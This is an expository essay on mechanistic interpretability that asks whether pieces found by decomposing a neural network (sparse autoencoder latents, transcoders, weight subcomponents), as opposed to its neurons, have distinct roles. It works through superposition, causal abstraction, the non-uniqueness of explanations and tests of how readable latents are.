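# Whether the parts found by decomposing a neural network have distinct roles when they are not its neurons

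## Neurons, learned pieces and the claim about their roles

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a neural network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. According to the paper, the field assumes that a network's internal components take on specific roles after training. That makes the choice of components important. A network is a very large collection of numbers without the visible boundaries between parts that an engine has, so researchers have to decide how to divide it.

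For some years, researchers usually treated the neuron as the basic part of a neural network. Many have since turned to other pieces, which they get from the network by a further round of training, and they often say that each of these learned pieces has a distinct role. It is not obvious what this claim means or what would show it to be true.

### Neurons and their trouble

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network carries a list of numbers, which each layer changes in turn. The list at a given point in the network, for a particular input, is called an activation vector, and it has as many dimensions as entries. The network's weights stay the same for every input once training has ended. They are arranged in weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one vector into another by making each entry of the output a weighted sum of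 the entries of the input.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In many models that function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

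$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,h.$$

Here $b$ is a list of constant offsets, or biases, and each entry of $h$ is a neuron. The network then adds the layer's output to the residual stream, the running vector for that token.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to start with neurons. In a stretch of the network where everything is linear, one could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have the same model in different coordinates. No single coordinate there is special. Neurons are different because the ReLU acts on each one separately, so the same change of coordinates would generally alter what the model computes. This makes the network somewhat more likely to line up what it represents with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee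 it.

Some neurons in image networks respond to curves and to little else. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early work on such neurons followed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual neuron as the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare in language models. Larger units are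 no better, since attention heads are also polysemantic and interventions on whole layers look too coarse.

A description in terms of neurons can still be accurate and useful. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), one of the first papers on decomposing a network's weights, grants that a neuron-by-neuron account of how inputs become outputs is perfectly accurate, and objects only that it "fails to carve the network at its joints". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their method in *Circuit Tracing* on other pieces, but say that one can also learn something by running it on neurons. The objection is that knowing what a polysemantic neuron did on one input tells you rather little about its role.

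### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in Korean or the picture containing a floppy ear. (Elhage and colleagues weighed several definitions and leaned towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.) A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so a wide layer can fit many more features than it has dimensions.

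A small case shows the mechanics. Take three features, A, B and C, and two dimensions to keep them in. Give each feature an arrow of length one, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

$$d_A = (1,\,0), \quad d_B = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_C = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To store an input, we add up the arrows of the features that are present, each scaled by its strength. To find out how strongly A was present, we take the dot product of the stored vector with $d_A$ (multiply the matching coordinates and add) and apply a ReLU. We do the same for B and C. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two is cos 120° = −½.

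| Features present | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B, both at 1 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, it is recovered exactly, because the ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When two are present at full strength, each is recovered at half its true value. If one of the two is weak, it disappears. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and nothing is recovered.

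Someone who inspects the two coordinates one at a time will see the first change for all three features, and the second rise for B and fall for C. Both coordinates therefore seem polysemantic, even though each of the three arrows represents a single feature.

The scheme therefore depends on features rarely being active together. If each of the three is active independently on half of all inputs, 57 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two, and those inputs give wrong readings. If each is active on one input in a hundred, the figure falls to 1 per cent.

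Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks find such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it as

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the arrow of feature $i$. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above. The ReLU turns out to be essential. Without it, the training loss behaves like

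$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

with $I_i$ for the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum falls as the network stores more features. The right-hand sum rises with any overlap between arrows, positive or negative, and in a linear network it always rises by enough to make extra features a bad bargain. Add the ReLU, and when only one feature is active a negative overlap costs nothing at all. That is why the −½ entries in the top row of the table do no harm.

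The network stored more features when they were rarer. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. When two features always occurred together and there was room for only one direction, the network kept their sum and discarded their difference, so no method could recover the two features separately from the activations.

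This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote the features into the data by hand, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they tried to remove superposition through training. For example, a network might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, though no directions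 overlap. So a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence that the network has directions that each represent one feature.

### What each method splits

If superposition does hold in a real model, the feature directions aren't known in advance and have to be inferred from the activation vectors alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if features are rare, each activation vector should be close to a weighted sum of a few directions from one long list. Finding such a list is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning.

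The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the simplest tool for it, and what it splits is activations. An encoder works out how strongly each direction is present in an activation vector $x$, and a decoder adds the directions back up:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and training adjusts all the weights and biases so that $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ while few of the $f_i$ are nonzero. The triangle's reading rule is such an encoder, with the three arrows as the rows of $W_e$ and every bias at zero. Each unit $i$, together with its direction, is called a latent, and the full list of latents is the dictionary. Many papers call the latents "features", which is unfortunate because the same word then refers to both a property of the input and the latent meant to capture it.

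SAE dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The encoder is deliberately crude, because Bricken and colleagues worried that existing stronger algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features. This worry only makes sense if one wants the latents to be the model's own and not just a convenient summary of its activations.

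Transcoders split something else, the way a layer turns inputs into outputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define one as a wide MLP with sparse activity that imitates a narrower, densely active MLP layer:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ has to match the layer's output, rather than its own input as an SAE's $\hat{x}$ does.

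The reason for the change is that SAE latents are awkward to connect. A typical SAE latent spreads over a great many neurons, so to learn how a latent before an MLP layer affects one after it, you have to go through all those neurons and their nonlinearities, and the answer differs from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that it helps to activate some later latent. It would leave open whether English surnames do the same elsewhere, or whether there are sentences where the Polish latent is active and the later one isn't. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ is

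$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i\cdot e_j\big),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes and $e_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ looks for. The part in brackets never changes, whatever the input. (Contributions that pass through attention need an extra term.) A cross-layer transcoder goes further and lets a latent that takes its input at one layer write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. When Ameisen and colleagues put such latents in place of a model's MLP neurons, they call the result a replacement model.

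Sharkey and colleagues object that SAEs find directions in activation space, which the network's mechanisms work on, rather than the mechanisms themselves. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) approximates each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$. Each subcomponent is the product of a column vector and a row vector, and there can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim as finding subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible mattering on any single input.

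### How much the claim says

"This piece has its own role" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in what they demand of the network.

The weakest reading of the claim is that whenever a piece is active, one particular kind of thing is present in the input. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. A stronger reading is that turning the piece up or down changes the model's behaviour in a way that is predictable from what the piece responds to. The strongest reading is that the network itself computes using the piece, so an account that left the piece out, or drew its boundaries differently, would be wrong about how the network works.

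Evidence that a latent is specific does not show that it influences the rest of the network, because an activation vector can contain information that no later weights use. A latent might track Korean text perfectly, and switching it off might still change nothing.

A piece's influence on the output doesn't establish that the network uses that piece, either. In the triangle, suppose a method returned an arrow at 60 degrees, halfway between A and B, and someone labelled it "A and B together". Adding that arrow to a stored vector raises the dot products for A and B by ½ each and lowers the one for C by 1. If A and B have known effects later in the network, adding the arrow will produce both, as the label predicts. Yet the network has only A and B, as separate parts. Elhage and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that cat and car are two features while cat-plus-car looks like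 a mixture.

The strongest claim doesn't guarantee the weakest one. A network could compute with a piece whose trigger matches no human category. Elhage and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might rely on a chemical pattern that nobody has yet recognised. A piece that responded to such a pattern would look polysemantic to people.

Researchers who use these methods mostly know how much the readings differ. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They don't choose, but think the recurrence of similar features in different models points towards the former. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation in a model, which is the strongest reading, but they concede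 that the notion of a feature remains fuzzy. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a rigorous way to test whether their latents capture what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether superposition itself is true or merely useful.

### The same result by other steps

Two people can put the same shuffled pack of cards in order by different methods. One picks up the cards one by one and slides each into its place among those already in hand. The other deals the pack into four suits, sorts each suit and stacks the piles. Both end up with the same ordered pack, so if you saw only the finished packs, you could attribute the first person's method to the second and still predict every result correctly. You would discover the mistake only by looking at the cards partway through the sorting.

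A set of pieces is behaviourally faithful to a model if it reproduces the model's outputs, and mechanistically faithful if it reproduces them by the same steps. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and add terms that correct the transcoder's errors, so that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's. They point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms, and they test for this by disturbing both in the same way and comparing how they react.

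In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to treat as preliminary, Olah (2025) argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders made this problem more serious than people noticed at the time. An SAE only describes what the activations contain, and a description in odd terms may be hard to work with but won't misrepresent the contents. A transcoder replaces a computation, and it can produce the right outputs by computing them in a different way.

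Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input, $y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns just these pieces. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent for that input alone, which detects the whole pattern and outputs the whole answer, although the original layer does not treat that input specially. The outputs are correct, but a small change to the memorising latent's first input changes the first three outputs, whereas the same change in the original layer affects only the first.

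The repetition and the pressure for sparsity together caused this. Using one latent for the whole pattern is sparser than using three for its three parts, and it also makes the explanation shorter. Sparsity is supposed to make the pieces readable, but here it favoured a false account of the layer. A transcoder for a single layer can drift only so far, since it has to match the original after every step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows them rewriting a chain of several steps as a sum of single-step connections in a small logical network with known workings. The resulting explanation fits the network's behaviour but leaves out the intermediate steps.

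## Whether something other than a neuron can count as a part

An explanation that leaves out a network's intermediate steps is wrong only if parts of the network actually carry out those steps. Deciding whether they do requires a standard for what counts as a part. Philosophers of science worked on this question well before language models existed, mostly with cells and brains in mind.

### What makes something part of a mechanism

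*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon. In a heart, the chambers and valves are entities, and contracting and closing are activities. Their organisation is the arrangement and timing that keep the blood moving one way.

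In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) describes how several philosophers fill in this definition. According to Machamer, Darden and Craver, entities have properties such as location, structure and orientation that let them engage in activities, and an entity's function is the role it plays through those activities. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say the scientist has to find the components, work out what each one does, and show how their organisation gives rise to the phenomenon. Craver draws a mechanism on two levels, with the system's activity at the top and each part's own activity below.

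A part therefore has to do something that contributes to the phenomenon. The thump of a heartbeat doesn't move any blood, so it isn't part of the pumping mechanism. Similarly, a latent that tracks Korean text without affecting anything later in the network wouldn't be part of the network's mechanism.

A part doesn't have to be visible or appear in a system's design. Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept components that scientists only infer, provided that the scientists then show that something in the system performs the function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could discover them. The comparison is limited, because physicists infer particles they can't see, whereas anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation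 and has to infer how to group them.

The philosophers' account allows directions and matrices as candidate parts, but it is much less helpful when two different groupings both seem to explain the network's behavior.

### Changing the coordinates

Elhage and colleagues' point that a linear stretch of a network has no special coordinates fits in one line. If the stretch multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and then by a matrix $B$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

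$$y = BAx = (BR^{-1})(RA)\,x.$$

Even if the third coordinate of the middle vector, $Ax$, stands for Korean text in one network, another network with identical behaviour has no coordinate that does. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to identify parts in this case.

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the output is $y = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)$. Writing $z$ for $Ax$, a change of coordinates $R$ now works only if some matrix $S$ can undo it after the ReLU, so that $S\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Rz) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $z$. For example, with two neurons and $z = (1, -1)$, the ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $z$ clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0, -\sqrt2)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, and no matrix can turn that into $(1, 0)$. Doubling the first coordinate does work, since $(2, -1)$ becomes $(2, 0)$ and we can halve the first coordinate to recover $(1, 0)$.

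The general case goes the same way. $S$ must be invertible, because the vectors on the right-hand side span the whole space. So $\mathrm{ReLU}(Rz)$ must be zero exactly when $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is, which means that $Rz$ has no positive entries exactly when $z$ has none. Applying this to vectors with a single $-1$ and zeros elsewhere shows that $R$ can't have negative entries, and by the same reasoning neither can $R^{-1}$. The only matrices that meet both conditions have one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. These matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

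This covers changes that work whatever the weights are, but particular layers can allow others. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = u$, two neurons with opposite inputs can pass on a number unchanged, and a layer made only of such pairs copies its input. Pairs aligned with any other set of perpendicular axes would copy it just as well, so the neurons in such a layer are special only in form.

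In the residual stream, the ReLU gives no direction even that much. Layers take from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and add to it in the same way, so, normalisation steps aside, it is like the linear case. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that all talk of directions there is arbitrary. Suppose one layer writes along a direction $d$ and a later layer measures the stream along a direction $e$. The effect of the first on the second depends on $e\cdot d$. If we change coordinates with $R$, then $d$ becomes $Rd$ and $e$ becomes $(R^{-1})^\top e$, and

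$$\big((R^{-1})^\top e\big)\cdot (Rd) = e\cdot d.$$

A change of basis changes the coordinates but not the relation between what one layer writes and what another measures. The argument rules out giving the axes special weight, but a direction can still stand out because activation vectors often lie along it or because later weights are sensitive to it.

But a method needs an extra assumption about what to look for to find such directions from activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who train a sparse autoencoder commit themselves to the theory that features are sparse and linear. The equations above show why they can't avoid a commitment of this kind.

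### Why this does not make neurons the units of meaning

The ReLU result shows in which coordinates the network applies its nonlinear function, but not what the values stand for. The next matrix takes weighted sums over all the neurons in the layer, so the network can use a pattern across several neurons just as well as the value of one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small hand-built example. The task comes from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation in the first pair, same or different, is also the relation in the second. In the network, four inputs of 0 or 1 stand for the objects, and the first two neurons are

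$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Both neurons are at zero when the first two objects match, and exactly one is active when they differ. A zero in $h_1$ alone doesn't show that the objects match, since $x_2$ might be larger. You need both neurons to tell, so the natural part here is the two neurons together.

Geiger and colleagues say that one of the main lessons of connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units, is that training by gradient descent tends to spread information over shared and overlapping patterns. Smolensky (1986) developed the idea that concepts in such networks are linear structures across many units.

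In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described a small network that had learned to judge sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", true or false. Every judgement used weights throughout the network, so they thought it made no sense to ask which weights held the sentence about dogs, or whether that sentence played a part in a particular answer. Common sense takes beliefs to be functionally discrete, in that one belief can guide an action while another has no effect on it. If human minds are networks of this kind, they argued, then there are no beliefs as common sense understands them. They also considered whether beliefs could be patterns of activity, but these soon pass, and people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else.

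Their example shows that no single unit or weight corresponds to one sentence, but something else in the network still might. A weight matrix can look mixed entry by entry and still be a sum of a few simple matrices, each of which matters for some inputs and has no effect on the rest. Such matrices would be functionally discrete and would last as long as the network does. Parameter decomposition is meant to find them. Whether trained networks contain them is an empirical question that the appearance of the individual weights can't settle.

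### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely when a network carries out a given algorithm, and it applies equally to neurons and to other parts. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. For the task with the two pairs, the algorithm has variables $B_1$ for whether the first pair match and $B_2$ for whether the second pair match, and an output $C$ for whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule, for example by fixing its value.

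Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. The match between them needs a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on the other, such that

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. In other words, if you alter the network, run it and translate the result, you should get what the algorithm gives after the corresponding alteration.

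Researchers usually test this by swapping values between runs. They give the network an input in which both pairs match, so the right answer is yes. Then they run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, take the value of whatever is supposed to be $B_1$, and put it into the first run. The algorithm now has one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the network's answer should change to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

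In the hand-built network, $B_1$ corresponds to the two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no sets of neurons that play this role in a network trained on the task. It did find the algorithm after rotating the space that a hidden layer's neurons span, with $B_1$ as a set of directions across those neurons. This is consistent with the result about ReLUs, because the ReLU still acts on the neurons as usual. The researchers rotate the activation vector, swap some of the rotated coordinates and rotate back before the network continues.

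Geiger and colleagues say that such a set of directions represents "the first pair match" only if it carries that information, the network uses the information, and the set can misrepresent the input. The last condition is hard to meet. If a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and so gives a wrong answer, it strictly implements a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. To call the exception a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits the network less well. Saying that a part represents something therefore means accepting some loss of accuracy for a more readable account of the network.

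### One decomposition or many

Sharkey and colleagues describe the problem as how best to carve a network "at its joints", Plato's image for dividing something into its natural parts. They hope that a better theory of why networks generalise will show what those parts are, and they concede that work based on causality hasn't yet produced a canonical set of units.

Williams and colleagues think the image is misleading because it suggests that a complex system has one natural division, whatever one wants to explain. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity of one part or explain it by a further mechanism of ion channels, and neither level is the real one. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction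 and intervention in different research contexts, rather than by how well it mirrors a network's "real" structure. They call this view explanatory pluralism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position in between. They agree that the best explanation depends on the reader's purpose and the precision it requires. But they also hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely its internal computation, and that a researcher's account may or may not match this step by step. They call such a match explanatory faithfulness, which is much the same as mechanistic faithfulness, and define it by how closely the intermediate values in the account match those in the network. This definition leaves open how to translate between the two sets of values when the account's variables are not neurons.

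As a view about levels, pluralism is common ground: nobody thinks that ion channels make nerve cells unreal.

A different problem with learned pieces is that two sets of them can divide the same layer into different parts, even at the same level and for the same purpose.

### When too many explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for disagreements of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

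The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search almost exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping values, and found that both could be located in the network with perfect accuracy, in 159 ways altogether. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of logic-gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

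These searches used neurons and sets of neurons, with no rotations, so keeping to the coordinates on which the ReLU acts doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. However, XOR is a very simple task, with only four distinct inputs to help distinguish one explanation from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model performs far more than four tasks but is also much larger, and nobody knows which difference has the greater effect on the number of explanations.

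With freer maps the trouble gets worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\tau$ may use any invertible transformation of each layer, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- no two inputs give the same activation vector at any layer;
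- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, each input produces a different vector, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from the vector and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the map can output a vector that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. The map has then done the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

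Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one test, models from Pythia, a family of open language models, had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted models with random weights with 100 per cent accuracy, even though those models can't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to that accuracy only for the fully trained model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs, but the experiments measured accuracy on inputs that the maps had not seen in training.

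The map for the random model is a problem for a pluralist who relies on prediction and intervention, because it predicts the results of swaps perfectly but describes nothing that the model learned. Williams and colleagues could answer that the map gives no understanding, which is surely right. But then understanding requires more than successful prediction, and presumably it requires in part that the network, rather than the map, does the computing.

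### Ways of narrowing the choice

One response is to accept that a network can have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. If the aim is to control a model, any explanation that allows control may be enough. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the strongest claim about learned pieces, that the network itself computes with them.

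Another option is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes in advance how networks store information, and that without the assumption there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. I think convenience isn't the only reason for the restriction, because a layer usually starts with a matrix multiplication, so the next layer can immediately use whatever a linear map can extract. But the restriction doesn't fit every network. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though they knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

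Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They note that SAE features are not a unique decomposition and that some individual neurons have interpretable effects, but they don't conclude that neurons are the right units. They also distinguish whether a piece matters from what it does. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but it recovers if they destroy the region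 permanently. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to the region's own function. Hu and colleagues argue that to establish what a piece does, researchers have to state the operation they think it performs and test predictions that rival accounts don't share.

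## Evidence from what the pieces respond to

Before researchers can test what a piece does, they need a guess, which usually comes from the inputs that make the piece active. This evidence bears most directly on the weakest claim about learned pieces, that each one is active only when one particular kind of thing is present.

### From examples to a label

To label a latent, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record how active the latent is on every token, and collect the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model reads these passages and describes what they have in common. The researchers then test the description on passages the describer hasn't seen.

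Bills and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure for neurons. In their test, called simulation, a language model is given only the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a new text. The score measures how closely the predictions track the real activity. Simulation takes a lot of computing, so later researchers used yes-or-no questions instead. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two such tests. In detection, a language model predicts from the label whether any token in a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether one highlighted token does.

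A careful person can choose more revealing test passages than these methods do. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It wasn't specific to Python, because it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages. It didn't respond to "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a latent for typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. Templeton and colleagues interpreted it as a latent for errors in code, though they suspect that other latents cover other kinds of error.

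Automatic labels are written with much less care. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent whose activity separated Italian items from others with a score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". A label like that would predict the latent's activity badly on new passages even though the latent is easy to understand, so a low score on that test can come from a bad label.

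The choice of passages can also make a piece seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing if you look only at the passages where they are most active, so they sampled evenly across the whole range of activity. Bills and colleagues had mixed the passages with the strongest activity with random ones. For a latent that is inactive on most random passages, that mixture mainly tests whether the judge can tell strong activity from none. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* rescored its labels on random passages alone and concluded that its high scores did not come from the passages with the strongest activity.

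### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose also question whether a latent needs a label, since a person might recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words. In their intruder test, a judge tries to find the intruder among five short passages. Four activate the latent, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. All four come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activity, so the judge can't rely on the strongest examples every time. A judge who guesses finds the intruder 20 per cent of the time.

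Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the passages came from the top tenth of activity. If judges guess whenever they don't recognise the pattern, a score of 65 per cent means they recognised it in about 56 per cent of trials. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

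Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores correlated at 0.85 with the human scores. It mostly scored lower than the humans, which suggests that it wasn't picking up convoluted patterns that people miss.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its range. If the latent stood for one thing that is either present or absent, weak and strong passages would look alike and the judge would have to guess. But when one of the weakest passages was placed among the strongest, the judge, another language model called Llama 3.1 70B, picked it out 51 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. Some latents may represent matters of degree, but then a strong passage should also stand out among weak ones, and the judge picked it out only around 13 per cent of the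 time, which is worse than chance.

The intruder test needs only a list of activating examples, so it works equally well for neurons and for subcomponents of the weights, and the examples needn't be text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Of 141 latents, 61 scored above chance at the 5 per cent significance level, where about seven would do so by luck. (The paper's own results use a stricter threshold, an accuracy of at least 0.5.) The researchers took these latents from a range of fairly low activation frequencies, because an earlier sample of more frequently active latents contained almost none that were clearly readable. An average readability score therefore depends a good deal on which latents are sampled.

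### Learned pieces against neurons

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs came from comparisons with neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and began with a few that they could check without relying on anyone's judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one of these latents is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

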